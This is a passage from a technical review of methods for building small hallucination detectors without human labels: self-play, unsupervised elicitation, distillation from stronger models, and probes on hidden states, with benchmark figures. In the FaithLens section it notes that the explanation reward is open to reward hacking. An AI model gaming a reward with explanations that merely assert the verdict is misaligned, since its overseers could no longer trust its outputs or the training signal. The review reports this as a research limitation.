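*Absolute Zero* (2025) avoids unreliable votes by having one model write and solve programming tasks, with a computer running the code to check the answers. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) calls this approach "grounded" and R-Zero "ungrounded". In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 46.4 with Absolute Zero, lower than with R-Zero. A perfect checker evidently does not guarantee a higher score, though R-Zero had the advantage of practising on mathematics. Absolute Zero's method also cannot check whether a summary is faithful, because a summary cannot be run like code.

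In *Zero-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), models labelled examples for their own prompts for up to nine rounds, and the accuracy of those labels fluctuated or fell after some rounds. By contrast, *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that pseudo-labels became more accurate over three rounds. That system starts with some human-labelled data and gradually moves to harder problems.

A plateau may also mean only that the training text has run out. In *RemoteZero* (2026), a model learned to find places in satellite images without labels, and its accuracy rose from 63.2% to 71.3% over six rounds before levelling off. When the researchers doubled the pool of data at each step, accuracy kept rising. *MM-Zero* (2026), in which a model generates its own images and questions about them, reports that the model was still improving at round five. These results support ANAH-v2's practice of adding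 new text in every round, but the exact number of useful rounds may not carry over because the tasks are very different from hallucination detection.

### Eliciting judgements of truth

The label-free experiment closest to hallucination detection uses no reinforcement learning. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) starts from the idea that a pretrained model already has a concept of truth and needs only to apply it consistently. Its algorithm looks for the set of labels that makes the most sense as a whole.

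It scores a set of labels as

U = α × P − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. For example, there might be four claims about the Eiffel Tower: that it opened in 1889, that it opened in 1899, that Gustave Eiffel's company built it, and that Thomas Edison's company built it. Labelling all four true creates contradictions, because a question can't have two different correct answers. Labelling only the 1889 and Edison claims true creates none, but the model predicts those labels poorly because no sensible rule connects them. Labelling only the 1889 and Eiffel claims true avoids contradictions and gives labels the model can predict well.

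Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It always accepts a change that raises the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, which helps it escape bad starting points. The model then trains on the finished labels.

Wen and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The task is to say whether a proposed answer is true, which amounts to detecting factuality hallucinations. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 90.9% accuracy with its own labels, against 92.0% with the correct labels and 81.9% with labels from GPT-4o. When the researchers made other label sets that were equally accurate but had random mistakes, the model learned less from them, so the usefulness of pseudo-labels depends on more than their accuracy.

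The main caveat for small detectors is model size. An 8-billion-parameter model did moderately worse when trained on its own labels than on correct ones. The gap was smaller on a different task, checking solutions to school mathematics problems, where it scored 77.0% with its own labels and 78.1% with correct ones. TruthfulQA also dates from 2021, so Llama may have seen its questions and answers during pretraining, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out.

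*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) suggests that the method works because the pretrained model favours, among the many sets of labels that could fit the data, those that follow a simple rule it learned in pretraining. The paper calls the labelling step unsupervised but the whole pipeline semi-supervised, since the labels still depend partly on what people wrote in the pretraining text.

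The method therefore can't find a rule the model has no reason to favour. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The algorithm did no better than chance. This is a problem for detectors because some labelling conventions are nearly as arbitrary. For instance, without examples, a model is unlikely to work out how RAGTruth treats statements that are true but unsupported.

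*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) then tested a range of label-free methods under harsher conditions. One method was a variant of Wen and colleagues' algorithm that uses less compute, in which a model's verdicts from one pass become the worked examples for the next. Hallucination detectors are likely to face two of the conditions tested.

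The first is a distracting feature that the model detects more readily than truth. On LIAR, a collection of statements rated by fact-checkers, most methods sorted statements by political leaning even when the prompt was about factual correctness. They also did worse on mathematics when the prompt included someone's agreement with a particular solution. A detector trained this way could flag unusual opinions or odd styles instead of false claims.

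The other problem is a shortage of errors. Canavan and colleagues trained some methods to spot malicious computer commands using sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, and did the same with correct and incorrect mathematics solutions. A good chatbot's output also contains few errors, and nobody can balance it properly without first knowing which responses contain them. OPDAI balanced its data using pseudo-labels, which works only if the labeller can already find the errors.

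Every method that Canavan and colleagues tested did significantly worse under these conditions than on ordinary datasets. Combining several label-free predictors or adding human labels from an easier task recovered only part of the loss.

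## Distillation experiments: a stronger model supplies the labels or the reasoning

In distillation, a small model (the student) trains on data from a stronger model (the teacher), whereas in self-play and self-training the small model learns mostly from data it produced itself. The teacher may supply verdicts or explanations, or it may write documents and claims whose labels follow from how it wrote them.

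Distillation has produced some of the strongest small detectors, so their scores are a target for detectors trained on self-generated data. The distilled detectors were trained with almost no new human labels, but they did reuse existing ones, which helps explain why several student models outscored their teachers.

### MiniCheck: documents with a fact missing

Simply asking a strong model to insert errors works poorly. In one *MiniCheck* experiment, GPT-4 added errors to summaries in a single step, and a detector trained on those summaries did worse than chance on a more demanding synthetic test set. *MiniCheck*'s main method therefore divides the work into small steps.

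One half of the synthetic data starts from about 400 claims that people wrote for Wikipedia. One claim was that over 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000.

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts, here the caravan's presence and the stadium's capacity.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination. For the capacity, they are that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people and that a renovation doubled this.
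3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all the sentences, so the document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document without one of the sentences, such as the one giving the old capacity. A reader now learns that the capacity doubled, but not to what, so the claim is unsupported.

The altered document still supports the smaller claim that the caravan was at the stadium. The same document can therefore appear in training with both labels, which prevents the detector from judging by the document alone. GPT-4 judged that 53% of the altered documents still supported the claim despite the omitted sentence, and the researchers discarded them.

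The other half starts from about 300 real news articles. GPT-4 summarizes a passage in one sentence, and a program deletes the passage's sentences one at a time. GPT-4 then judges whether the remaining text still supports each fact in the summary. Its judgment becomes the label, so this is distillation in the ordinary sense.

The training data has a Wikipedia half and a news half, each with about 7,000 examples. Three researchers checked a sample and found that 80% of the Wikipedia labels and 78% of the news labels were correct. The detector trained on these examples and part of ANLI reached an average balanced accuracy of 74.7 on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 75.3 for GPT-4.

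Adding the synthetic data raised the same model's score by 14.8 points, from 59.9 to 74.7, but more than half of that gain came from a better-placed cutoff. When the researchers tuned the cutoff separately for each dataset, the model scored 75.1 with the synthetic data and 69.1 without it, a gain of 6.0 points.

### FactCG: longer chains of facts

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FactCG*, found that MiniCheck's synthetic claims are simpler than those models actually make. They counted how many linked facts a reader must combine to verify a supported claim. Only 6% of the claims in MiniCheck's news-based data needed three or more, compared with 16% to 25% in RAGTruth, depending on the task.

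To make harder claims, GPT-4o first turns a document into a graph whose nodes are people, places and things and whose links are the relations the document states between them. A program picks a chain of three or four links, and GPT-4o writes a claim that mentions everything in the chain. To make an unsupported version, GPT-4o deletes one link from the document and leaves the claim unchanged.

Lei and colleagues demonstrate the deletion with a passage that says a species of moth lives in India and that India is the seventh-largest country by area. Together, these facts support the claim that the moth lives in the world's seventh-largest country. GPT-4o removes India's rank, so the passage still mentions the moth and India but no longer supports the claim.

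The label follows from the edit, so no model judges the finished example. Lei and colleagues argue that GPT-4o's ability as a judge therefore doesn't limit the detector. This is plausible, because deleting a known fact is easier than checking a claim against a long document. But the label is wrong if the rest of the document still implies the deleted fact, and FactCG has no equivalent of the check that removed 53% of MiniCheck's altered documents.

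This method produced 2,068 examples. Another 14,646 came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, a similar dataset, after GPT-4o turned each question and answer into a statement. Lei and colleagues added all of these to MiniCheck's training data.

Their best detector has about 400 million parameters and scored 77.2 on LLM-AggreFact, against 75.9 for GPT-4o. That score depends on cutoffs tuned on human-labelled examples from each dataset. With one fixed cutoff, it scored 75.6, slightly below GPT-4o. They also trained two other base models, and neither benefited from the new data when scored with the fixed cutoff.

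They then tested whether the detectors use all the evidence by taking claims that need at least two sentences of support and deleting one of those sentences. After the deletion, the best FactCG detector rejected 45% of the claims it had correctly accepted before. The same base model trained on MiniCheck's data alone rejected 38%. Both detectors therefore still accepted most of these claims on incomplete evidence.

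### FaithLens: explanations that help another model

FaithLens, the detector that Si and colleagues built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, uses the same 52,268 examples as FactCG and adds a teacher's reasoning. The teacher is DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, the version of DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning switched on. It reads the 35,554 examples from ANLI and MiniCheck and writes a rationale, a short explanation for the user and a verdict for each. Three filters then remove about two thirds of them:

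- The label filter discards an example if the teacher's verdict disagrees with the label already in the data. This removes 14,258 examples, or 40%.
- The explanation filter compares how confident the untrained Llama model is in the correct label with and without the explanation. It discards 4,363 examples in which the explanation doesn't help.
- The diversity filter groups the examples into ten clusters and takes the most central one from each as a probe. It then puts each candidate into the prompt as a worked example, and keeps it only if Llama becomes more confident in the correct label for at least five of the ten probes. This removes 5,004.

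Llama trains on the remaining 11,929 examples, then goes through reinforcement learning on 16,714 new examples from FactCG. The algorithm is GRPO, as in Hallucination Self-Play. Each output can earn one point for a correct verdict, one for the correct format and one for a useful explanation. An explanation counts as useful if a copy of Llama without this training reaches the correct verdict when given the document, claim and explanation.

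In one published example, the claim is that the Lanham Act and the FTC Act both prohibit deceptive advertising. The document covers the FTC Act. FaithLens generates an explanation that the claim is not fully supported because the document lists several other federal laws but never mentions the Lanham Act. A user can easily check this explanation against the document.

The explanation reward is open to reward hacking, because an explanation that simply asserts the right verdict might also persuade the untrained model. Replacing the untrained model with DeepSeek, a stronger reader, made the reward less useful, and the average quality rating that GPT-4.1 gave the explanations fell from 90.4 to 86.5. Si and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek can ignore a bad explanation and still get the answer right.

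### FaithLens against frontier judges

The test covers twelve tasks. Eleven come from Seo and colleagues' relabelled version of LLM-AggreFact, and the other is HoVer, whose claims can require evidence from up to four Wikipedia articles. The cost is for about 1,200 verdicts.

| Detector or judge | Average macro-F1 | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FaithLens | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
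| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, the teacher | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | $11.40 |
| o3 | 82.1 | $8.80 |
| o1 | 76.8 | $140.60 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | $7.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 56.3 | not given |

FaithLens's average score is 0.3 points higher than GPT-5.2's, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-5.2 scores higher on seven of the twelve tasks and ties on HoVer. FaithLens has the higher average mainly because it leads by 6.3 points on one-line news summaries and by 7.4 on summaries of council meetings.

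The judges in the table had no worked examples in their prompts. When Si and colleagues added worked examples, o1 rose from 76.8 to 85.1 and GPT-4o from 76.1 to 82.5. They did not try this with GPT-5.2, which would need to gain only 0.4 points to pass FaithLens. Seo and colleagues report 85.4 for o1 without worked examples, on a test set that adds two datasets to these twelve. Those two datasets are probably too small to explain the difference from 76.8, so other details of the setup may matter as well.

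An 8-billion-parameter detector can match GPT-5.2 when GPT-5.2 is given a plain prompt, but it is unclear whether the detector would still match it if GPT-5.2 were given a good prompt. The comparison also doesn't cover judges newer than GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025.

FaithLens's cost advantage is much more certain, even over the teacher. At the price in the table, the teacher's explanations for all 35,554 training examples would have cost about $36. FaithLens costs more to run than the original MiniCheck because it writes a rationale and an explanation before each verdict.

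### What each part of FaithLens contributes

Si and colleagues also trained versions of FaithLens with parts of the method missing.

| Version | Average macro-F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning on all 52,268 examples, without explanations | 79.1 |
| No filters | 81.2 |
| No reinforcement learning | 82.6 |
| No training on the teacher's explanations | 83.4 |
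| No label filter | 83.5 |
| No diversity filter | 85.0 |
| No explanation reward | 85.7 |
| No explanation filter | 85.8 |
| Full method | 86.4 |

Plain fine-tuning on the existing labels accounts for 22.8 of the 30.1 points that Llama gains, or about three quarters. Llama's low starting score makes its total gain look unusually large. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size, gains 11 points, from 73.9 untrained to 84.9 after the full method.

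The model that scored 83.4 is perhaps the most informative result. It skips the first training stage, which teaches from DeepSeek's explanations, and goes straight to reinforcement learning on FactCG's examples. It scores within a point of DeepSeek, so the explanations add only about three points, much less than the labels do.

### Where the labels come from

The 52,268 labels behind FactCG and FaithLens have several origins.

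| Source | Examples | What determines the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ANLI | About 21,000 | Human judgements |
| MiniCheck, from Wikipedia claims | About 7,000 | GPT-4 omits a sentence, then checks the result |
| MiniCheck, from news articles | About 7,000 | GPT-4's verdict |
| HotpotQA | 8,213 | The known answer, or GPT-4o's deletion of a link |
| MuSiQue | 6,433 | Whether the dataset lists the question as answerable |
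| FactCG, from news articles | 2,068 | GPT-4o's deletion of a link |

ANLI supplies about 40% of the total and nearly 60% of the examples that DeepSeek explained. Its examples are also unusually hard, because *MiniCheck* chose ones that earlier models had got wrong while people were building the dataset.

Other distilled detectors also use ANLI. Seo and colleagues trained ClearCheck, an 8-billion-parameter detector, on 57,000 ANLI examples and about 25,000 synthetic ones that require several steps of reasoning. The much larger Llama-3.1-405B wrote the synthetic examples and the rationales. A later 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck uses 14,000 ANLI examples and 21,000 written by the same Llama model.

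It is unclear how much the human labels contribute. The MiniCheck results show that ANLI alone trains a poor detector. The FaithLens version that scored 83.4 used neither ANLI nor MiniCheck's data, so human judgements of whether a text supports a claim may not be essential. That version still depended on people in other ways, because its examples came mostly from quiz datasets with known answers, and a model trained on MultiNLI, another human-labelled dataset, had selected the harder HotpotQA examples.

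### How a student can outscore its teacher

Each of these detectors scored higher on the twelve tasks than the model that produced its training data did with a plain prompt, whereas a student that copied all its teacher's verdicts would also copy the mistakes.

| Detector | Its score | Stronger model | That model's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FactCG | 78.2 | GPT-4o | 76.1 |
| ClearCheck | 80.1 | Llama-3.1-405B | 75.8 |
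| MiniCheck, 7B version | 80.7 | Llama-3.1-405B | 75.8 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 84.4 |

With FaithLens, the main reason is probably the label filter. It discards the teacher's answer whenever that answer disagrees with the existing label, so the student never imitates it. Suppose the existing labels are right 80% of the time, the teacher is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are then right on 68% of examples and both wrong on 3%, so they agree on 71%. The labels that survive the filter are right in 68/71 of cases, or about 96%, which is more accurate than either source alone.

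This calculation is idealized. DeepSeek agreed with only 60% of the existing labels, so the examples were harder or the labels worse than assumed. Both sources can also make the same mistake on a confusing example. Even so, removing the filter lowered FaithLens's score by 2.9 points, more than removing either of the other two filters did.

After filtering, reinforcement learning rewards the student for verdicts that match the labels in FactCG's data. DeepSeek, the teacher, plays no part in this stage, so the student can learn from examples that DeepSeek would get wrong.

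FactCG has no label filter of this kind, but it relies on a similar gap between producing an example and judging one. Its lead over its teacher also depends on the prompt. GPT-4o scores 82.5 when its prompt includes worked examples, well above FactCG's 78.2.

### Self-training compared with distillation

*Winning Big with Small Models* (Lewis, White and colleagues, 2025) compared self-training with distillation in models that answer questions about a Samsung Smart TV user manual, not in hallucination detectors. Training models on their own outputs reduced hallucinations about as much as training them on outputs from stronger models such as GPT-4o. Synthetic training data also worked better than data from crowdworkers.

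The researchers had not expected self-training to do so well. They propose that the reason is exposure bias, the mismatch between the text a model sees in training and the text it writes in use. A student that learns from GPT-4o is trained to continue GPT-4o's text but has to continue its own in use, a problem that self-training reduces. Exposure bias should hardly affect a detector that outputs only "yes" or "no", though it might affect one that writes a long rationale first.

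The closest comparison for detection is the TruthfulQA experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which a model learned more from its own labels than from GPT-4o's. But that model was much larger than the detectors here, and it judged claims about the world without being given a document.

Hallucination Self-Play and FaithLens were scored on different versions of RAGTruth with different measures, so comparing their scores can't show how much a small detector gains from a stronger model. A fair test would repeat FactCG's procedure with the small model writing the claims and deleting the links itself, and keep everything else the same. The difference in scores would show how much GPT-4o helps.

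### Newer detectors of 2026

In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained a small classifier on HaluEval that reached an F1 of 91.5. It scored about 97 on question answering and 96 on summaries, but only 82 on dialogue. HaluEval's errors are synthetic, so these scores don't measure how well the classifier would catch natural ones. Hiding the source documents lowered F1 on summaries by 24%, which suggests that the classifier compares each summary with its source.

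They also used preference training to make a 500-million-parameter model hallucinate less. Its hallucination rate fell from 85.5% to 37.7%, but they measured both rates with the classifier itself, so any hallucinations it tends to miss would not be counted.

Other recent work uses a stronger model to label examples for a classifier that reads the answering model's internal activity. In *DRIFT* (2026), GPT-4o labels a model's answers as right or wrong by comparing them with known answers, and a small detector learns to predict those labels from the model's internal state. By default, the detector uses only the state produced while the model reads the question, so it can give a warning before the model starts to answer. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) combines a language model's verdicts with two automatic checks, one for matching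 text and one for similar meaning. Both methods need the stronger model only to prepare the training data.

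## Experiments with small classifiers that read a model's internal signals

The detector in *DRIFT*, which learns from the answering model's internal state, is an example of a probe. As a language model writes, each of its layers turns every token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and estimates whether the answer is hallucinated. The simplest kind computes

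p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. In a model with 7 billion parameters, h has about 4,000 numbers at each layer, so the probe has about 4,000 weights and trains in seconds.

Training a probe normally requires answers with ground-truth labels. Researchers have tried four substitutes for these labels: the geometry of the model's hidden states, the model's confidence, the agreement among its answers to the same question, and verdicts from a stronger model.

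Many of these studies report AUROC, the probability (in percent) that a probe gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50, and a perfect probe reaches 100. AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff for flagging answers, so even when it is high, choosing a good cutoff may still require labels.

### Splitting unlabelled answers by direction

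Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, start from a large set of unlabelled answers. They assume that most answers are correct, and that the hidden states of hallucinated ones lie unusually far from the average in a few directions. The method has four steps:

1. Take the hidden state at the last token of each answer and subtract the average over all answers.
2. Find the k directions along which the hidden states vary most, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition.
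3. Score each answer by its squared distance from the average along those directions, giving more weight to directions with more variation.
4. Label answers above a cutoff as hallucinated and the rest as correct, then train a small neural network on these pseudo-labels.

With Llama-2-7B, the classifier trained on pseudo-labels had an AUROC of 78.6 on TruthfulQA, between 76 and 78 on two other question-answering datasets, and 94.0 on a fourth. The same kind of classifier trained on true labels scored 81.0 on TruthfulQA, only 2.4 points higher.

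That gap is too small to measure reliably on this dataset, and the true gap could be close to zero or twice as large. When Du and colleagues trained on 500 unlabelled answers instead of 512, the score fell from 78.6 to 75.5, and a different random split of the questions gave 76.4.

The method also used labels for tuning. Du and colleagues chose the layer, the number of directions and the cutoff on 100 validation questions with known answers. On TruthfulQA, that is about one labelled answer for every five unlabelled ones. They also compared scores to choose which part of the layer to read. Those scores match their main results, so they appear to have made this choice using the test questions. For another model, OPT-6.7B, this choice changed the score by 4.2 points.

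### The model's own verification as a label

*Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) presents a method called IRIS. The method prompts Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason step by step about whether a statement is true and to give the probability that it is correct. A probe learns to predict this probability from the model's hidden state at the end of the reasoning. The probability is a "soft" label because it can take any value between 0 and 1.

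Many of these labels are wrong, so training mixes each one with the probe's current prediction:

target = β × label + (1 − β) × prediction

If β is 0.8, the model states a probability of 0.9, and the probe predicts 0.3, the target is 0.78. A label that doesn't fit the pattern of the others therefore has slightly less influence.

The table gives accuracy on three datasets. True-False consists mostly of short statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. HaluEval2 has ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions, and HELM has passages that six models wrote to continue Wikipedia articles.

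| Detector or judge | True-False | HaluEval2 | HELM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, asked to reason and decide | 87.5 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| IRIS | 90.4 | 70.6 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4o | 91.0 | 75.6 | 69.6 |
| The same probe, trained on true labels | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 |

IRIS comes close to GPT-4o, again a weak baseline, on two of the three datasets. The last row is more informative because it shows that training without true labels lowers the score by 0.9 points on True-False, 6.2 on HaluEval2 and 9.4 on HELM. The probe's inputs are the same with or without true labels, so the hidden states must contain information about errors that the model's stated confidence doesn't capture.

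The HaluEval2 average calls for some caution. IRIS and three other probes with different inputs or labels, including the one trained on true labels, all score 93.2 on its open-domain questions. Each probe probably gives every statement in that category the same verdict.

True labels also influenced the design of IRIS. Srey and colleagues used stated probabilities because they were better calibrated than a measure based on token probabilities, and checking calibration requires knowing which statements are true. They also compared training settings by accuracy on HELM. Two other loss functions (the formulas that training minimizes) scored 62.5 and 58.2, so a poor choice could have erased the whole gain over asking Llama directly. They describe only a training set and a test set, which suggests that these comparisons used test labels.

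IRIS needs very little data. It reached 84.6% accuracy with 32 unlabelled statements from True-False and 86.3% with 32 statements that Llama wrote itself. A probe trained on one topic lost about three points on average when tested on another. The labels are more fragile, since adding "I think the answer is false" to the prompt made all the stated probabilities fall to zero, which left them useless for training.

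### Disagreement among repeated answers as a label

A model that has learned a fact tends to give the same answer each time, while one that is guessing tends to vary. Semantic entropy measures this variation in meaning and ignores differences in wording. Suppose a model answers ten times when asked what year the Eiffel Tower opened. Seven answers amount to 1889, two to 1899 and one to 1887. The semantic entropy is

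−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed.

Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of computation. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) do it only during training. Their probe learns to predict from the hidden state of a single answer whether semantic entropy is high or low. The boundary between high and low is set from the entropy values themselves, so it requires no ground-truth labels. To compute the entropy, a second model groups the sampled answers by judging whether they imply each other. They used DeBERTa, a small language model, for short answers and GPT-3.5 for full sentences. Small models of this kind usually learn the task from human judgements like those in ANLI, so the method relied indirectly on some human labels.

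Kossen and colleagues tested five language models on four question-answering datasets. On datasets the probes had not trained on, semantic entropy probes did better than probes trained on true labels. The semantic entropy probes did worse than sampling ten answers, which takes far more computation. The researchers suggest that uncertainty is easier to find in a hidden state than correctness, because uncertainty is a property of the model while correctness depends on the outside world.

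Only this one of the four substitutes beat true labels, and it did so on unfamiliar questions. IRIS was compared with true labels on familiar questions, where probes trained on true labels have their greatest advantage.

### Labels from a judge that sees evidence

*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) introduces InnerExpert, a probe for models built from many small subnetworks called experts. In each layer, a router picks a few experts for each token. InnerExpert measures how uncertain the router's choice is, how much the chosen experts' outputs differ and how often the model has used each expert. It also uses summaries of the hidden states and of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. The probe scores every token, and the answer's score is the highest token score.

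The training data comes from 2,318 questions about the news of 2024 and 2025. The model answers each question twice, once with a reference text and once without. GLM-5.1, a stronger model, then compares both answers with the text and lists the words it doesn't support. No human labels the data, but training on GLM-5.1's labels is a form of distillation.

These labels measure faithfulness to the reference text more than factual accuracy. For a question about which director won an award, the reference text mentioned the director of "Barbie" but didn't name her. Gemma 4, one of the two models tested, correctly answered "Greta Gerwig", but GLM-5.1 marked the answer as hallucinated.

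The test used news questions from the first half of 2026 and four other datasets. The probe version with the best average reached an AUROC of 91.2 for Gemma 4 and 88.2 for the smaller OLMoE. HaluNet, an earlier design trained on the same labels, reached 90.1 and 85.1. For individual tokens, InnerExpert scored only 75.3 and 73.6. Every trained detector in the comparison learned from GLM-5.1's labels, so it is unclear how much human labels would have helped.

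The scores also measure agreement with GLM-5.1, because it labelled the test answers too. One human annotator agreed with it on 86.5% of 200 training answers. Half of those were answers where GLM-5.1 disagreed with a crude text-similarity check, so GLM-5.1 may be more accurate on typical answers.

A more serious problem is that the probe may have learned to detect whether the model had a reference text. In the training data for Gemma 4, GLM-5.1 marked 85.4% of the answers written without a reference text as hallucinated, but only 13.3% of those written with one. A classifier that detected only the presence of a reference text would have an AUROC of 86 on these answers. The test sets also mix the two kinds of answers, so a fairer test would score each kind separately.

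The cutoff did not transfer well either. Fonseca and colleagues chose it to maximize F1 on the labelled training data. For Gemma 4's tokens, the version with the best AUROC had an F1 of 78.2 on the 2026 news questions, but between 11.6 and 17.5 on the other four datasets. It still ranked tokens usefully on those four, but anyone deploying it would need labelled examples to set a new cutoff.

### Simple probes are enough for paired examples

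Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, asked whether probes need to be as elaborate as some recent ones are. They used paired examples, in which a dataset supplies both correct and hallucinated responses. The model processes each response rather than writing its own, and the probe reads the hidden state at the last token.

A simple probe like the one at the start of this section, with a penalty on large weights, averaged an AUROC of 95.2 across three models and three datasets. None of twelve more complicated designs did better. Most of the signal lay along a single direction, from the average hidden state of correct responses to that of hallucinated ones. Position along this direction alone gave an AUROC of 83.4. Removing the direction from the hidden states lowered the AUROC to 49.9, about chance level.

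The simple probe was trained on true labels, so its result shows how complicated a probe must be but doesn't test whether labels are needed. Two label-free methods did poorly in the same test. HaloScope scored 60.6, and contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values, scored 53.7. HaloScope probably misses the signal because it looks for the directions along which the hidden states vary most, and the useful direction accounts for less than 3% of the variation. HaloScope was also designed for answers the model generates itself, as Lee and colleagues point out.

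The high score on paired examples did not carry over to generated answers. In a small test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, a probe scored 94.3 on the pairs, but the direction learned from those pairs scored 47.7 on 817 answers the model wrote. Directions learned from different datasets were also nearly perpendicular to one another.

Lee and colleagues have evidence that the direction is related to truth. Pushing the model's hidden states along it made the model less truthful on TruthfulQA, and removing the direction made the model more truthful. Response length explained little of the probe's success. Even so, the 95.2 result is very weak evidence of how well a probe would catch natural errors.

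### Consistency as a stand-in for truth

Semantic entropy probes rely on the assumption that consistent answers are likely to be correct, and IRIS relies on a similar assumption about confidence. Both assumptions fail when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. True labels would mark such answers as wrong, but that may not solve the problem.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested this with ten open-weight models. Each model learned to predict its own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the training used the correct answers. Accuracy here means the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Consistency is

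1 − H / ln M

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. It is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option.

Suppose a model choosing among four options gives 97% probability to a wrong one and 1% to each of the others, including the correct one. Its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is about 0.88. A probe that has learned to track accuracy should output a very low confidence score, while one that has learned to track consistency will output a high one.

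After training, the correlation between the confidence that the models stated in words and their accuracy on the test questions rose from 0.04 to 0.73. But on most of the test topics, which differed from the training topics, the predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on new medical topics, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was often very confident about questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the score from guessing among four options, although its actual accuracy was often lower.

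Arithmetic was the exception, with the Qwen model's predictions correlating at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency, probably because the test problems closely resembled the training problems. When Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, the predictions again tracked consistency. Across all the datasets, the further a question was from the training data, the closer the prediction was to consistency.

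This helps explain why Kossen and colleagues found that semantic entropy probes transferred better than probes trained on true labels, since consistency was the signal that transferred in this study. It also suggests that some of the advantage of true labels in the IRIS comparison might disappear on new topics. Models trained on true labels learned where they make mistakes on familiar topics, but not a general way to detect confident errors. The study covers only fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning, so these findings may not hold for larger models or longer answers.

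How much this matters depends on how often models are consistently wrong, which two recent studies suggest can be common. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models took a graduate economics exam in five waves. Without added pressure or a request for an explanation, they were right 55% of the time, but their final answers changed only 0.7 times on average across the waves. *Gaokerena* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Med-Gemma, a medical model, chose the same option in all five runs on each of 168 questions from a Persian medical exam, yet its accuracy was below 40%. Semantic entropy would be zero for every question, so it could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

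Consistency and accuracy can move in opposite directions. *Gaokerena* trained another model on Persian medical text, and the model's accuracy rose by 4.2 points, but the number of questions it answered the same way in every run fell from 44 to 10.

The recall of any detector that relies only on consistency is therefore limited by how often the model repeats the same wrong answer. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, varying its answer on 12 of them and repeating the same wrong answer on the other 8. A perfect semantic entropy probe can flag the 12, but to flag the other 8 it would also have to flag the correct answers that the model repeats just as consistently, so its recall can't usefully exceed 60%. More unlabelled text would not raise that limit. Majority votes over a detector's own verdicts have the same weakness.

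One possible remedy is to combine several signals. Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, ask the model whether its answer is true, then train one probe on the answer and another on that verdict. If the verdict is yes, the answer and the verdict are either both right or both wrong, and if it is no, exactly one of them is right. Training the probes to follow this rule improved detection. But the probes learn from known correct answers, and Mi and colleagues warn that the model's verdict can itself be a hallucination.

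### Probes compared with separate detectors

A probe can estimate the risk of hallucination even when the user supplied no source document, whereas MiniCheck and FaithLens need a document to check the answer against. Kossen and colleagues also found signs of semantic entropy in the hidden state at the end of the question, so a probe can estimate the risk before the model answers, as the detector in *DRIFT* does.

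Most probes also need little computation, although collecting many signals can be slow. In Fonseca and colleagues' tests, collecting standard internal signals added less than 10% to the time needed to write an answer, while InnerExpert roughly tripled that time.

The main practical limitation is that a probe needs a model's hidden states, which a company using a closed model over the internet normally can't see. IRIS avoids this by having an open model assess the closed model's text, but then detection depends on what the open model has learned. Each new model also usually needs its own probe.

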